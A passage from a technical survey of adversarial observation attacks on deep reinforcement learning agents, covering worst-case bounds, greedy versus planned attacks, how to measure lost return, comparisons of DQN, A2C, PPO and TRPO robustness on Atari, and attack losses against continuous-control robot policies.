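If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no agent can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only if δ is below 100/19,802, or about 0.005. This means the attack must shift less than about half a percentage point of probability in every state. For a greedy DQN agent, δ is either 0 or 1, so the theorem guarantees either no loss or a loss of at most 19,802.

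A more direct argument gives a tighter limit. Imagine an attacked and an undisturbed copy of the agent in the same state. We can pair their random choices so that they take different actions with a probability of at most δ. Until they first differ, they earn the same rewards, and afterwards the attacked copy can lose at most everything that is left. With rewards between 0 and 1, this gives

loss ≤ [1/(1 − γ)] · δ/(1 − γ + γδ)

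For δ = 0.005 the limit is 33, compared with 99 from the theorem. For δ = 0.01 it is 50, and for δ = 0.1 it is 92. An agent whose first wrong action ends all further reward can lose this much, so no limit based on δ alone can be lower. A useful guarantee would have to account for how much return the wrong actions lose in the particular game.

Zhang and colleagues used the theorem to justify a training penalty on changes in the action distribution. In the penalty, they replaced the maximum over all states with a sum over the states the agent visits in training, which is much easier to compute. A small sum doesn't guarantee a small loss of return, because δ could still be large in a state that training never reached.

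### Greedy and long-horizon attacks

Any attack that respects the budget leaves the return at least as high as the worst-case return, so an experiment with one gives an upper bound on the worst-case return but no lower bound. A per-step gradient attack can miss the worst case because it may not find the best perturbation at a given step, and because it doesn't plan beyond that step.

The Bellman equation for the strongest adversary uses V_min, the value under continued attack, which planning would require. Ordinary Q-values assume that the attack stops after the current step. In their survey, Wu and colleagues similarly criticize existing attacks for assuming that the attacked policy performs about as well as the original. An attack on the agent's top action doesn't use future values at all.

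Suppose an agent is heading for a prize, and an attacker can perturb its input to send it either across open ground, where its expected return is 7, or onto a narrow bridge, where its expected return is 9. Further perturbations do no harm on open ground, but one more on the bridge makes the agent fall and earn nothing. A greedy attacker chooses the open ground because the expected return is lower there, which leaves the agent with 7. An attacker who plans ahead can reduce the return to 0 by sending the agent onto the bridge and perturbing its input again.

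An adversary that plans ahead can defeat an agent even when the agent has no neural network to exploit. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) stored an agent's policy for a small grid of cells in a table. The agent earned 1 for reaching a target and lost 1 for entering a trap. Without an attack, it always reached the target. The adversary could only report a neighbouring cell in place of the true one, yet the strongest adversary repeatedly drove the agent into a trap, because the agent's route left no room for an error of one cell. The researchers then computed a policy with eight memory states for the same adversary, and it earned nearly the full reward. They didn't let the adversary adapt to the new policy, so the result shows only that memory helps against a known attack.

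The researchers trained the attacker by reinforcement learning so that it could plan in larger problems. The attacker is a second network that reads the true state and outputs a perturbation, and it earns −r whenever the agent earns r. It treats the agent as part of its environment, so it needs no gradient from the policy. On a simulated four-legged robot, the agent's return fell from 5,687 to 1,759 under the per-step MAD attack and to −872 under the trained attacker. The researchers put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing this attacker because a network trained this way only approximates the strongest adversary.

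On Atari frames, such an attacker would have to choose 28,224 numbers at every step. In PA-AD, an attack by Sun and colleagues, a "director" trained by reinforcement learning instead chooses how the agent's action probabilities should change, which takes at most 18 numbers. An "actor" then uses the policy's gradient to find a perturbation that pushes the probabilities as far in that direction as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one of the strongest adversaries always pushes to this limit, so doing so does not rule out the strongest attack.

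The proof applies to the best possible director, and a trained one may be much weaker. In Wang and colleagues' test on Pong, for instance, PA-AD did much less damage than the per-step KL attack. Because a long-horizon attack depends on how well it was trained, an evaluator should run both long-horizon and per-step attacks and report the lower return.

Oikarinen and colleagues estimate the worst case without training an attacker. At each step, they compute bounds on the policy's output, list every action that a perturbation within the budget could make the policy choose, and make the agent take the one with the lowest probability at the true observation. They call the total reward the Greedy Worst-Case Reward and regard it as a good estimate of the return under the strongest attack. It needs one playthrough, whereas checking every combination of possible actions would take exponentially many.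 The estimate can be too low because loose bounds may list actions that no perturbation can trigger, or too high because the greedy choice ignores later steps.

WocaR-RL, a 2022 training method, estimates a worst-case value for each action and mixes it with the ordinary value. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) explains that the estimate comes from convex relaxation and gradient steps, so the method needs no extra interaction with the environment, unlike training a learned adversary alongside the agent.

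### Measuring the return lost

Many games have a lowest possible score, such as −21 in Pong and 0 in Freeway. Once an attack reaches it, a stronger attack can't lower the score further. Two attacks that both bring a Pong agent to −21 may differ greatly in strength. To compare them, the evaluator would have to lower the budget until one of them fails. An agent that presses buttons at random also scores close to −21, so an attack can reach this score by making the agent play badly, without steering it toward any particular behavior. Scores can drop further in simulated robot tasks, where an agent can earn less than it would by standing still.

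To compare games, researchers often turn the loss into a share. Dividing by the natural return doesn't work for Pong, where a fall from 21 to −21 would be a loss of 200%. A better measure is

normalised drop = (natural return − attack return) / (natural return − lowest score)

which is 100% for the same fall. Yet it can still flatter a bad agent. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Hopper, the vanilla agent's return dropped by 77%, from 3,168 to 734. An agent that had trained under constant attack dropped by only 41%, but that was from 6.1 to 3.6, and it had never learned to hop. Readers need both returns as well as the drop.

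Averages over a few episodes are noisy. The "±" in most of these papers is the standard deviation between episodes, and the uncertainty of an average over n episodes is that figure divided by √n. On RoadRunner, Zhang and colleagues' most robust agent averaged 44,638 ± 7,367 over 50 episodes without an attack and 44,732 ± 8,060 with one. The uncertainty of the difference is about 1,500 points, so the 94-point gain is too small to distinguish from noise. With ten episodes per average, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments, the same variation would make the uncertainty about 3,500. A score of −21.0 ± 0.0 shows no variation because every episode received the lowest possible score.

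Running more episodes reduces the uncertainty about one trained agent, but not about other agents trained with the same algorithm. Each training run starts from random weights and collects its own data, so two runs with identical settings can produce agents that differ greatly in robustness. In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each method, attacked them all and reported the one with median robustness. The median agent is a much better basis for comparing methods than a single agent or the best of several. With only three runs, there is a one-in-four chance that all of them fall on the same side of the method's true median.

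They also reported, for each agent, the lowest return from hundreds of attackers. This makes it less likely that a strong attack goes unnoticed, but the lowest of many noisy averages is partly due to luck. The evaluator can correct for this by rerunning the chosen attacker on new episodes and reporting that result.

### When the attack makes the task unsolvable

An agent's return under attack may be low mainly because the perturbations remove information that any policy would need to play well. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent crossing a narrow bridge. In open country, the agent can recover even if an attacker hides almost everything from it. If the attacker hides everything while the agent is on the bridge, crossing becomes virtually impossible, however long the agent has trained. A robust agent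 should take another route if there is one, but if there isn't, it learns nothing from training under this attack.

They therefore define attacks that leave part of the reward within reach. Let Q* be the value of an action to the best policy without an attack, Q*_worst its value to the best policy against the strongest attack, and Q*_ξ its value to the best policy against attack ξ. The attack is α-reward-preserving for that state and action if

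Q*_ξ ≥ Q*_worst + α·(Q* − Q*_worst)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the constant in the bound. If an action has a value of 100 without an attack and 0 under the strongest attack, an attack with α = 0.6 must leave a value of at least 60 for an agent that adapts to it. The permitted perturbation size then varies by state, and is small on the bridge and large in open country.

Nobody knows the best policies for a realistic task, so Schott and colleagues use a slowly updated copy of the agent instead. A critic estimates the return for 40 perturbation sizes, each three quarters of the one before, and the method finds the largest size that meets the target. It then draws the size at random, so that most perturbations stay below that limit. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, agents that had trained against a constant perturbation size performed well against that size and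 worse against others. Agents trained with α = 0.6 had higher returns at every size tested and without an attack. The evidence comes from one task with three training runs per setting. The copy of the agent may also fail where a better policy would succeed, so the method can't guarantee that a task remains solvable.

In the three-state example, the task remains solvable even though the adversary controls every observation. An agent that knows it starts in state 1 and remembers its own actions can move once, then stay and collect the full 100. The policy that is best without an attack loses all of this return because it has no memory and relies only on the current observation.

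The simplest way to prove that an Atari task is still solvable under attack is to find another agent that solves it under the same perturbation budget. On Pong, Zhang and colleagues' certified agent scores 21 under any perturbation of up to one grey level, at least in the episodes tested. The perturbed frames must therefore still have contained enough information to win, and the vanilla agent scored −21 at the same budget because its network failed. No such proof exists for the ℓ1 attacks that can move the ball, and a different policy might do no better against them.

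## Which Atari agents lose most

In 2017, Huang and colleagues ran the first experiment to compare training algorithms under attack. They concluded that agents trained with DQN lose more than agents trained with A3C or TRPO. Later work supports part of this ranking, but the reason DQN agents lose more is much less clear.

### Four games and three algorithms

Huang and colleagues chose Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders to cover a range of situations. Pong has one opponent and one ball, while Chopper Command and Space Invaders have several enemies at a time. Every policy used the same network of roughly 680,000 weights, with two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters and a layer of 256 units, so architecture can't explain differences between the algorithms.

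For each of the 12 combinations of game and algorithm, the researchers trained five policies from different random starting weights. They kept up to three that scored within 80% of the maximum over the last ten training iterations, so the comparison involves at most 36 policies. Some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, had only one qualifying policy. The researchers attacked the policies with FGSM under three norms and several budgets, and averaged each result over ten episodes.

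The attack significantly lowered the return in every game and for every algorithm. In many cases, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 was enough to cut it by half or more. DQN policies lost the most, especially under ℓ∞ perturbations on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Huang and colleagues write that policies trained with TRPO and A3C "seem to be more resistant". They don't single out Chopper Command, so the gap between DQN and the other two algorithms was presumably smaller there.

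### What "more vulnerable" can mean

Which agent loses most can depend on whether the loss is measured in points, as a share of the agent's return, or by its final score. In a later experiment on Seaquest by Sun and colleagues, an attack reduced a DQN agent's score from 10,650 to 3,820 and an A2C agent's from 1,752 to 356. (A2C is a version of A3C in which the parallel copies of the agent update the weights together.) The DQN agent lost almost five times as many points, but the A2C agent lost a larger share, 80% against 64%. The attacked DQN agent still scored more than twice as much as the unattacked A2C agent.

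The budgets also differed, since the attacker could change each pixel by 0.005 for the A2C agent but only by 0.0005 for the DQN agent. A fairer measure would be the smallest budget that halves each agent's return, which requires a curve of return against budget for every agent. Huang and colleagues plotted such curves, so their comparison doesn't depend on a single budget.

Comparing two trained agents takes less evidence than comparing the algorithms that trained them. Ten episodes may be enough to show that one DQN policy loses more under attack than one A3C policy. To show that DQN training produces more fragile policies, an experimenter needs many training runs and has to rule out other differences between the groups.

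### Rival explanations for the DQN result

One such difference is how the agents choose actions. DQN agents always take the action with the highest Q-value, while A3C and TRPO train policies that sample their actions. If there are two actions and the network scores the right one higher by 1, a greedy agent is right every time, and an agent that samples from the softmax is right 73% of the time. If an attack reduces the right action's lead by 0.8, the greedy agent is still always right, but the sampling agent is right 55% of the time. With a reduction of 1.2, the greedy agent is always wrong, and the sampling agent is right 45% of the time. So with equally sensitive networks, the greedy agent would do better under weak attacks and worse under strong ones.

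An experimenter could test this by making the A3C and TRPO policies act greedily. The 2017 data can't separate the effect of sampling from the effect of training, because the two always changed together.

The attack also differed slightly, because only the DQN agents needed the artificial softmax described earlier. This difference is unlikely to explain the result. The softmax tends to weaken the attack when Q-values lie close together, so a better attack on DQN would widen the gap.

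The loss could have made the other algorithms look more robust than they are. A policy network's scores, unlike true Q-values, have no natural limit, so they can more easily saturate the softmax and leave FGSM without a gradient. Using the margin between the top two scores as the loss for all three kinds of agent would remove most of this concern.

Unequal training is harder to dismiss. Each TRPO policy trained for 2,000 iterations of 100,000 steps, and each A3C policy for 200 iterations of a million steps. Both come to 200 million steps, which took one and a half to two days. The DQN policies also trained for two days, but on a different type of machine, and the paper doesn't give their total number of steps, so they may have differed from the other policies in experience and skill.

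Differences in training could bias the comparison in either direction. Behzadan and Munir found that FGSM changed their DQN's action less often as training progressed, so a DQN with less training might be more fragile. But an agent that plays badly has little return to lose, so too little training can also make an agent look robust. Comparing agents that earn the same return without an attack would help, though they may still have learned very different policies.

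Selecting the runs that performed best without an attack changes which policies the comparison describes, though it doesn't by itself favour DQN or its rivals. If only one of five runs qualifies, that run is unusually good and less representative than three qualifying runs would be. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li and colleagues argue that standard policy-gradient training tends to produce policies with a high return without an attack but little robustness. If so, picking the highest-scoring runs could also pick the more fragile policies. However, Li and colleagues experimented on simulated robots, and Huang and colleagues' results don't include the rejected runs.

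Luck could also explain these results. The Seaquest comparison has one A3C policy and at most three DQN policies, so the A3C policy would be the most robust at least a quarter of the time even if the algorithm made no difference. Agreement between games is only limited evidence against luck, because if chance alone decided which of the three algorithms came last in each game, one of them would come last in at least three of the four games a third of the time. This calculation ignores the size of the gaps, and wide gaps are harder to attribute to chance.

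Another possible explanation is that DQN agents learn action scores that are closer together. The correct Q-values of several actions in an Atari game are often nearly equal, whereas training can keep pushing a policy network's action scores apart as long as one action is slightly better. An attack may therefore change a DQN agent's action more easily, even when both networks react equally strongly to a changed frame. This explanation overlaps with the one about greedy choice, and telling them apart would require measuring the gaps between scores in both kinds of network.

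### One A3C agent on Pong

Kos and Song studied only A3C on Pong, but in more detail. Their agent samples its actions, yet FGSM defeated it at a budget of 0.001, so sampling alone doesn't protect an agent. The same agent tolerated random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel, which typically has an ℓ2 norm more than 11 times that of the FGSM perturbation.

They also varied how often the attacker intervenes, with the budget fixed at 0.001. Perturbing only every tenth frame was not very effective. The agent had nine clean frames after each perturbed one, and in Pong a paddle that has moved the wrong way can often get back in time. But computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine frames in between worked as well as computing a new one for every frame.

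In a third version, the attacker perturbed a frame only if the agent's own critic estimated the state's value at above 1.4, when the agent was close to winning a point. This took about 120 perturbations per episode, compared with 125 for the attack on every tenth frame, and did much more damage. The critic's estimate was evidently a good enough guide in this game, although a high value doesn't guarantee that the next action matters, since the agent may already have hit a shot that the opponent can't reach.

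Kos and Song then let the agent continue training while they added either random noise or FGSM perturbations to every frame. Once it played well again, they froze its weights and attacked it with budgets of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. With enough noise or perturbation during retraining, the agent became resistant to FGSM, even at budgets much larger or smaller than the one used in retraining. They call these results preliminary and note that slower, optimisation-based attacks might still succeed.

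Finally, they mapped the agent's actions around one frame. One axis followed the FGSM perturbation, and the other followed a random direction at right angles to it. At each point, they added the corresponding perturbation to the frame, sampled the policy seven times and coloured the point by the most common action. The map was fragmented, with different actions scattered close together, even after they merged the six joystick actions into the three that matter in Pong (up, down and no movement). Retraining seemed to fragment it further, although the retrained agents were more robust.

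Part of this fragmentation may come from the sampling. If a policy chooses one action 60% of the time and another 40%, the less likely action wins a vote of seven samples 29% of the time, so a large region in which the probabilities never change would look speckled. Retraining on noise could also make the policy less certain, which would add speckles without adding real boundaries. A map of the probabilities would show how much of the fragmentation comes from sampling. The agent also tolerates random noise, which is another reason to doubt that harmful boundaries are as dense in every direction as the map suggests.

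### DQN against A2C

Sun and colleagues provide a better test of the 2017 ranking, with returns averaged over 1,000 episodes. They attacked DQN and A2C agents with the loss that Huang and colleagues used, among others. Five games appear for both algorithms. The share lost is the normalised drop, measured down to −21 in Pong and to 0 in the other games:

| Game | DQN budget | DQN return | Share lost | A2C budget | A2C return | Share lost |
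|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 → −10 | 74% | 0.0005 | 20 → −4 | 59% |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 → 819 | 50% | 0.001 | 1,615 → 1,062 | 34% |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 → 30 | 87% | 0.001 | 258 → 139 | 46% |
| Road Runner | 0.0005 | 46,278 → 17,012 | 63% | 0.002 | 34,367 → 9,198 | 73% |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 → 3,820 | 64% | 0.005 | 1,752 → 356 | 80% |

In Pong, Alien and Tutankham, the DQN agent lost a larger share of its return than the A2C agent, although its attacker had a smaller budget. The two agents' natural returns were similar in these games, so higher starting scores don't explain the DQN agents' larger losses. Alien gives the clearest comparison because the natural returns were only eight points apart. In Road Runner and Seaquest, the A2C agents lost a larger share, but their attacker had four and ten times the budget, respectively, so those two games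 don't show which agent is more vulnerable.

The order in the first three games doesn't depend on the attack loss. The DQN agent also lost a larger share in those games when Sun and colleagues added momentum, maximised the KL divergence, or used PA-AD, their own attack with a trained director. Against a greedy agent, PA-AD is designed to change the action directly by raising the score of a target action above all the others. The softmax in the original attack is therefore unlikely to have produced the order.

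With 1,000 episodes, noise between episodes is negligible. On Alien, for instance, the uncertainty of each average is below 20 points, while the attacked agents' scores differ by 243. But more episodes can't replace more training runs, and they don't separate the effect of greedy action choice from that of training.

Tekgul and Marchal (2021) compared three algorithms directly in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They trained DQN, PPO and A2C agents on Pong, Breakout and Freeway with the same network architecture and attacked them with budgets of up to 0.01. FGSM was the most effective of their attacks. At the largest budget, it destroyed the performance of every agent except the PPO agent on Freeway. Results at that budget show that all three algorithms are vulnerable, but they can't be used to rank the algorithms because eight of the nine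 agents failed.

The 2017 finding about DQN has thus held up fairly well in comparisons with A2C, a close relative of A3C. There is much less evidence on TRPO. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), described earlier, includes TRPO agents, but it is meant to compare attacks rather than agents.

The ranking also applies only to undefended agents. Tekgul and Marchal downloaded defended DQN agents that Zhang and colleagues had trained and attacked them with FGSM at budgets of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05:

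| Agent | No attack | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, undefended DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −19.9 | −20.5 |
| Pong, defended DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | −14.6 | −21.0 |
| Freeway, undefended DQN | 34.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Freeway, defended DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 21.1 |

With a perturbation budget of 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels, the defended Pong agent still won every point, while the scores of the undefended PPO and A2C agents in the same study collapsed. Choosing actions by Q-value therefore does not necessarily make an agent fragile. However, doubling the budget removed almost all of the protection on Pong.

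The defended agent scored about 21 on Freeway at the largest budget, and four other attacks in the study brought it to nearly the same score, between 20.9 and 21.1. The agent may have stopped responding to the traffic and just kept walking forward, which scores some points in a road-crossing game. Similar behavior could explain why the PPO agent withstood attack on Freeway, although Tekgul and Marchal didn't test for it.

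### PPO on pixel games

Evidence is mixed on whether PPO shares the apparent resistance of its predecessor, TRPO. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) compared PPO with A2C on nine Atari games, using agents from a public collection. Each agent played 100 games, and an FGSM attack began halfway through. The researchers repeated this with ten random seeds and measured the total return gained or lost relative to the same agent without an attack.

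Under constant attack, PPO generally did as badly as A2C or worse, and it lost much more on Qbert and Space Invaders at the highest budgets. Fujimoto and colleagues concluded that these A2C agents were more robust. But the PPO agents scored higher in every game when not attacked, so they had more points to lose. An agent that falls from 1,000 to 100 loses more than one that falls from 500 to 0, but it still plays better under attack. The ten seeds varied only the games, so each comparison involved one trained PPO agent and one trained A2C agent.

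When attacks came at random times, PPO's forecast performance was usually higher than A2C's, but the prediction intervals overlapped except on Pong, where PPO was clearly better. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that PPO agents recover well when they see clean frames. How often the attacker acts can thus affect which algorithm looks more robust.

Two A2C agents in this study, on Asteroids and Road Runner, lost nothing or improved slightly under constant attack, perhaps because their preferred actions were often poor. The study's attack budgets are hard to compare with others because their size depends on the pixel scale. Returns changed markedly once ε reached 0.5, which is half a grey level if pixels run from 0 to 255, but half the range from black to white if they run from 0 to 1.

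Undefended PPO agents can also fail under attack on Atari. In *Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023), PGD with a budget of five grey levels reduced one PPO agent's score from 1,350 to 0 and another's, on a different game, from 42,970 to 10,003. The second agent kept almost a quarter of its score, whereas a budget of one grey level reduced undefended DQN agents' scores to almost nothing in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The agents and attacks differ, so this is only weak evidence that PPO is more robust.

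A stronger hint that the training algorithm affects robustness comes from Procgen, a set of games with program-generated levels, where an agent can train on some levels and play others. Oikarinen and colleagues tested PPO agents on three of these games and found that undefended PPO, like A3C, was quite robust to small PGD attacks. However, their network was much larger than the one in their Atari experiments, and the levels varied more, so these differences may explain the robustness instead.

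*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) describes undefended PPO as the most robust existing model on the Procgen game Jumper. Agents trained with a new defence, which exposes them to increasingly strong attacks, earned more than twice the reward of undefended PPO on that game at attack budgets of ten grey levels or more.

Most papers on PPO keep the algorithm fixed and vary the attack or the defence. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022), for example, compares several attacks on PPO agents for Boxing, Space Invaders and Carnival. Such experiments can't show whether a DQN agent would have lost more.

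### Why some games are more fragile

How much an agent loses can depend as much on the game as on the algorithm. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a budget of 0.0002 cut a DQN agent's return on Pong by 74%. On Boxing, five times that budget lowered the score only from 96 to 53. With a budget of 0.00075 on both games, the DQN agent lost 87% of its return on Tutankham and 50% on Alien.

Several features of Pong probably contribute to its agents' large losses. The ball is tiny, the agent must be in the right place at a particular moment, and each miss loses a point that the agent can't win back. The score also drops to its minimum quickly, because the opponent scores whenever the agent plays badly. In Space Invaders, an agent that moves almost at random can still hit some of the enemies, so its score has less room to fall. These explanations are plausible, but testing them would require altering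 one feature of a game at a time.

The most harmful attack loss also varies by game. On Road Runner, the DQN agent scored 5,765 points when the attacker pushed it towards its worst action and 17,012 when the attacker pushed it away from its best action. On the other six games in the DQN test, pushing the agent away from its best action did more damage. This may be because particular mistakes do severe harm in Road Runner, while frequent small mistakes do more harm in the other games. A ranking of games might therefore change with the attack loss used.

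### A standard benchmark in 2026

In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) built a software library that runs the same attacks on different kinds of agent. Their first results cover DQN, PPO and, for continuous actions, soft actor-critic (SAC). The two tasks are landing a spacecraft and driving on a motorway, where the agent observes eight and 25 numbers respectively instead of pixels. For each agent, they averaged the return over budgets from 0 to 0.05 and divided it by the return without an attack, so a value of 1 means no loss.

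On the landing task, the DQN agent scored 0.79 under FGSM and 0.85 under PGD, while the PPO agent scored 1.28 and 1.43, so PPO appears to gain from the attacks. Mohan and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because the PPO agent was barely better than a random one before the attacks and small perturbations sometimes helped it. Dividing by a low natural return also magnifies small changes. The three algorithms used the same default settings but produced agents of very unequal skill, a problem that also complicates the 2017 comparison.

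The ranking of the algorithms on the landing task changed with the attack. SAC did worst under PGD, at 0.59, but better than DQN under FGSM, at 0.97. The library limits perturbations by the ℓ∞ norm for discrete actions and by the ℓ2 norm for continuous ones, so the same budget doesn't allow the same perturbations in both cases.

On the driving task, the PPO agent scored 1.000 under all three attacks and with every defence, including some that distort the observation so much that the SAC agent lost most of its return. An agent whose actions depended on its observations would be unlikely to score the same under such different distortions, so the PPO agent may have learned to take the same action whatever it observed.

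## Attacks on the state inputs of continuous-control policies

An attack on an Atari agent succeeds at a time step if it changes the agent's chosen action. Success is harder to define for a robot policy, which outputs one number for each joint instead of choosing from a set of actions. Almost any perturbation changes all of these numbers a little, so the attacker has to decide which changes count as harmful, and the available losses are based on very different definitions of harm.

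Let s be the true state vector, ŝ the perturbed one, and π(ŝ) the policy's action at ŝ. For a PPO agent, π(ŝ) is the mean of the policy's Gaussian action distribution.

Many of the experiments also use deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm with two networks. The actor outputs a single deterministic action, and the critic estimates Q(s, a) for any state and action. Training moves the actor towards actions with high Q estimates. DDPG is off-policy, so it learns from stored experience, including steps that older versions of the actor took.

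### Shrinking the action

The simplest loss ignores the task. Pattanaik and colleagues attribute it to Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, whose 2017 paper *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning* trained policies on perturbed states. The attacker minimises

‖π(ŝ)‖²

which is the sum of the squared torques. In effect, the attacker tries to make the robot's motors go slack. If J is the matrix of derivatives that describes how each torque responds to each input, the gradient is 2Jᵀπ(ŝ). The attacker needs no critic, and the gradient is usually nonzero at the true state.

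Slack motors will make a hopping robot fall over, but they do little harm to a pole that already stands upright, because it needs hardly any force. Many MuJoCo rewards also subtract a small penalty for large torques, which the agent avoids under this attack. Pattanaik and colleagues call the objective a heuristic and object that it doesn't guarantee a damaging action. Their objection is fair, although the gradient they proposed instead also has a flaw.

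### The critic's gradient through the actor

Pattanaik and colleagues use the critic to identify bad actions. Their naive sampling attack on DDPG works much as it did on cart-pole, except that the actor computes an action for each randomly perturbed state and the critic scores that action in the true state.

Their gradient attack differentiates the critic's value with respect to the state, and the state appears in it twice:

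∇Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)) = ∂Q/∂s + Jᵀ ∂Q/∂a

The term with J describes how the perturbation changes the action and how the action changes the value. The second term describes how much lower the value would be if the robot were really in a different state. An attacker who can only alter the observation can't change the robot's current state, so the second term is irrelevant and can point the search in the wrong direction.

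Zhang and colleagues call this a glitch. In their corrected version, the attacker minimises

Q(s, π(ŝ))

with the critic's first input fixed at the true state. Only the term with J remains. They found that this form worked better. The original attack does have some protection, because it tries several points along its gradient direction and scores them at the true state, but it can only choose among points on that one line.

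The flaw is worst on the first gradient step. DDPG trains the actor to choose the action with the highest Q-value, and at a maximum the slope ∂Q/∂a is zero. If training had succeeded completely, the original gradient at the true state would contain only the irrelevant term, and the corrected gradient would be zero. Real actors only come close to the maximum, and some torques sit at their limits, so some slope normally remains. A random starting point would still be a sensible precaution.

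PPO agents have no Q(s, a) to attack, because their critics estimate only V(s). Zhang and colleagues therefore include a "critic attack" that minimises V(ŝ), the value of the perturbed observation. This attack still wrongly evaluates the perturbed observation instead of the true state, and it no longer accounts for the action the policy takes. As with the critic-based attack on Pong, an observation with a low estimated value may still lead to a good action in the true state.

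### The largest change in action

The maximal action difference attack (MAD) needs no critic, only the KL divergence between the action distributions at s and ŝ. When both are Gaussians with the same spread σᵢ for joint i, the divergence reduces to

D(ŝ) = ½ Σ ( (πᵢ(ŝ) − πᵢ(s)) / σᵢ )², summed over the joints

so a change counts for more in a joint where the policy normally varies little. A DDPG actor has no spread, and the attacker simply sets every σᵢ to 1.

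As with discrete actions, the gradient of this loss is zero at the true state, because the loss grows with the square of the perturbation η. Zhang and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the gradient and, under an ℓ∞ budget, keep only the sign of each component of the sum. The first step therefore moves each input up or down at random. Later steps follow the gradient, which by then points away from the true state.

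When the budget is small, η and −η give almost the same squared loss. The random first step of the search can therefore determine whether a joint gets too much torque or too little, and the direction of the error may change from one time step to the next. If it does, the errors could partly cancel over a stride. An attacker could test for this by starting each search from the perturbation used at the previous time step.

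### Four losses on a made-up robot

Suppose a robot leans by an amount s, and the right torque is equal to the lean. A perfect policy outputs π(ŝ) = ŝ. Too little torque is dangerous and too much is nearly harmless:

Q(s, a) = 10 − s² − 20(s − a)² when a is below s

Q(s, a) = 10 − s² − (a − s)² when a is above s

The true lean is 0.5, and the attacker can shift the reported lean by up to 0.1.

| What the attacker optimises | Reported lean | Value lost |
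|---|---|---|
| Smallest action, ‖π(ŝ)‖² | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Lowest V(ŝ) | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Lowest Q(s, π(ŝ)) | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Largest action difference | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.20 or 0.01 |

The V(ŝ) attacker makes the robot observe a larger lean than it has, because states with more lean have lower value. The robot then corrects slightly too strongly and loses almost no reward. With the same perturbation budget, the corrected loss does twenty times as much damage. The action-difference attacker's loss is the same for a larger or a smaller lean, so noise determines which one the robot observes.

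Shrinking the action works here only because too little torque is the dangerous side. If the penalties were reversed, that attack would be the harmless one, and the V(ŝ) attack would do the damage by luck. The corrected loss would find the harmful side in both cases, provided that the search covers both sides. Because the policy is perfect, the corrected gradient is also zero at the true state, and a search that starts slightly to the right would end at 0.6.

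### Robust Sarsa

To use the corrected loss against PPO, the attacker needs a Q-function that PPO never learns. Zhang and colleagues train one after the agent is finished, in an attack they call Robust Sarsa. (Sarsa is an older learning rule, named after the sequence of state, action, reward, state and action from which it learns.) The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Run the finished agent and record each state s, action a and reward r, along with the next state s′ and next action a′.
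2. Fit a new critic by reducing the squared error [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]², so that each estimate agrees with the reward plus the discounted estimate one step later.
3. While fitting, also penalise λ·max (Q(s, â) − Q(s, a))², where the maximum covers all actions â close to a.
4. Attack the agent by minimising Q(s, π(ŝ)) with the new critic.

The policy's weights no longer change, so the critic estimates one policy's values and doesn't have to chase a moving target.

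Step 3 includes the penalty because the attack uses only the critic's slope. The recorded actions all lie close to what the policy normally does, and a network can fit their values well while still having steep, meaningless slopes between them. The penalty flattens these slopes, which would otherwise send the attacker in useless directions. Actions are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the neighbourhood around each recorded action widens during training from zero to 0.05 in every coordinate. A convex relaxation bounds the maximum. Zhang and colleagues try several values of λ and keep the critic that produces the most damaging attack.

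They also combine the critic's value and the action difference in a weighted sum. Because Q-values can be much larger than the squared differences, balancing the two usually requires giving the critic most of the weight.

These critics' estimates assume, like all ordinary Q-values, that the attack stops after the current step.

### PPO agents under five attacks

Zhang and colleagues set their budgets on normalised states. One unit is roughly one standard deviation of the quantity in question, so a budget of 0.075 lets the attacker misreport a joint angle by about 7.5% of its usual variation. The robots are Hopper, with one leg, Walker2d, with two, and Humanoid, which has a full body and far more inputs. Each return is an average over 50 episodes:

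| | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 11 | 17 | 376 |
| Budget ε | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| No attack | 3,168 | 4,620 | 5,271 |
| Random noise | 2,915 | 4,480 | 5,648 |
| Critic, lowest V(ŝ) | 1,799 | 4,589 | 5,494 |
| Action difference | 1,505 | 4,469 | 1,140 |
| Robust Sarsa | 779 | 914 | 1,036 |
| Robust Sarsa and action difference | 734 | 927 | 884 |

On Walker2d, the drop in return depends heavily on the attack's loss function. Robust Sarsa removes 80% of the policy's return. With the same budget and against the same weights, the V(ŝ) attack removes less than 1%, which is less than random noise removes, and the action-difference attack removes 3%. Given the variation between episodes, that 3% is only about one and a half times the uncertainty of the average. An evaluator who ran only the V(ŝ) and action-difference attacks would call the policy robust.

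The action-difference attack is weak on some robots but cuts Humanoid's return by 78%. The V(ŝ) attack cuts Hopper's return by 43%, perhaps because an observation that looks like a fall provokes a violent correction, but it does no measurable harm on Humanoid. Its success on one robot is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

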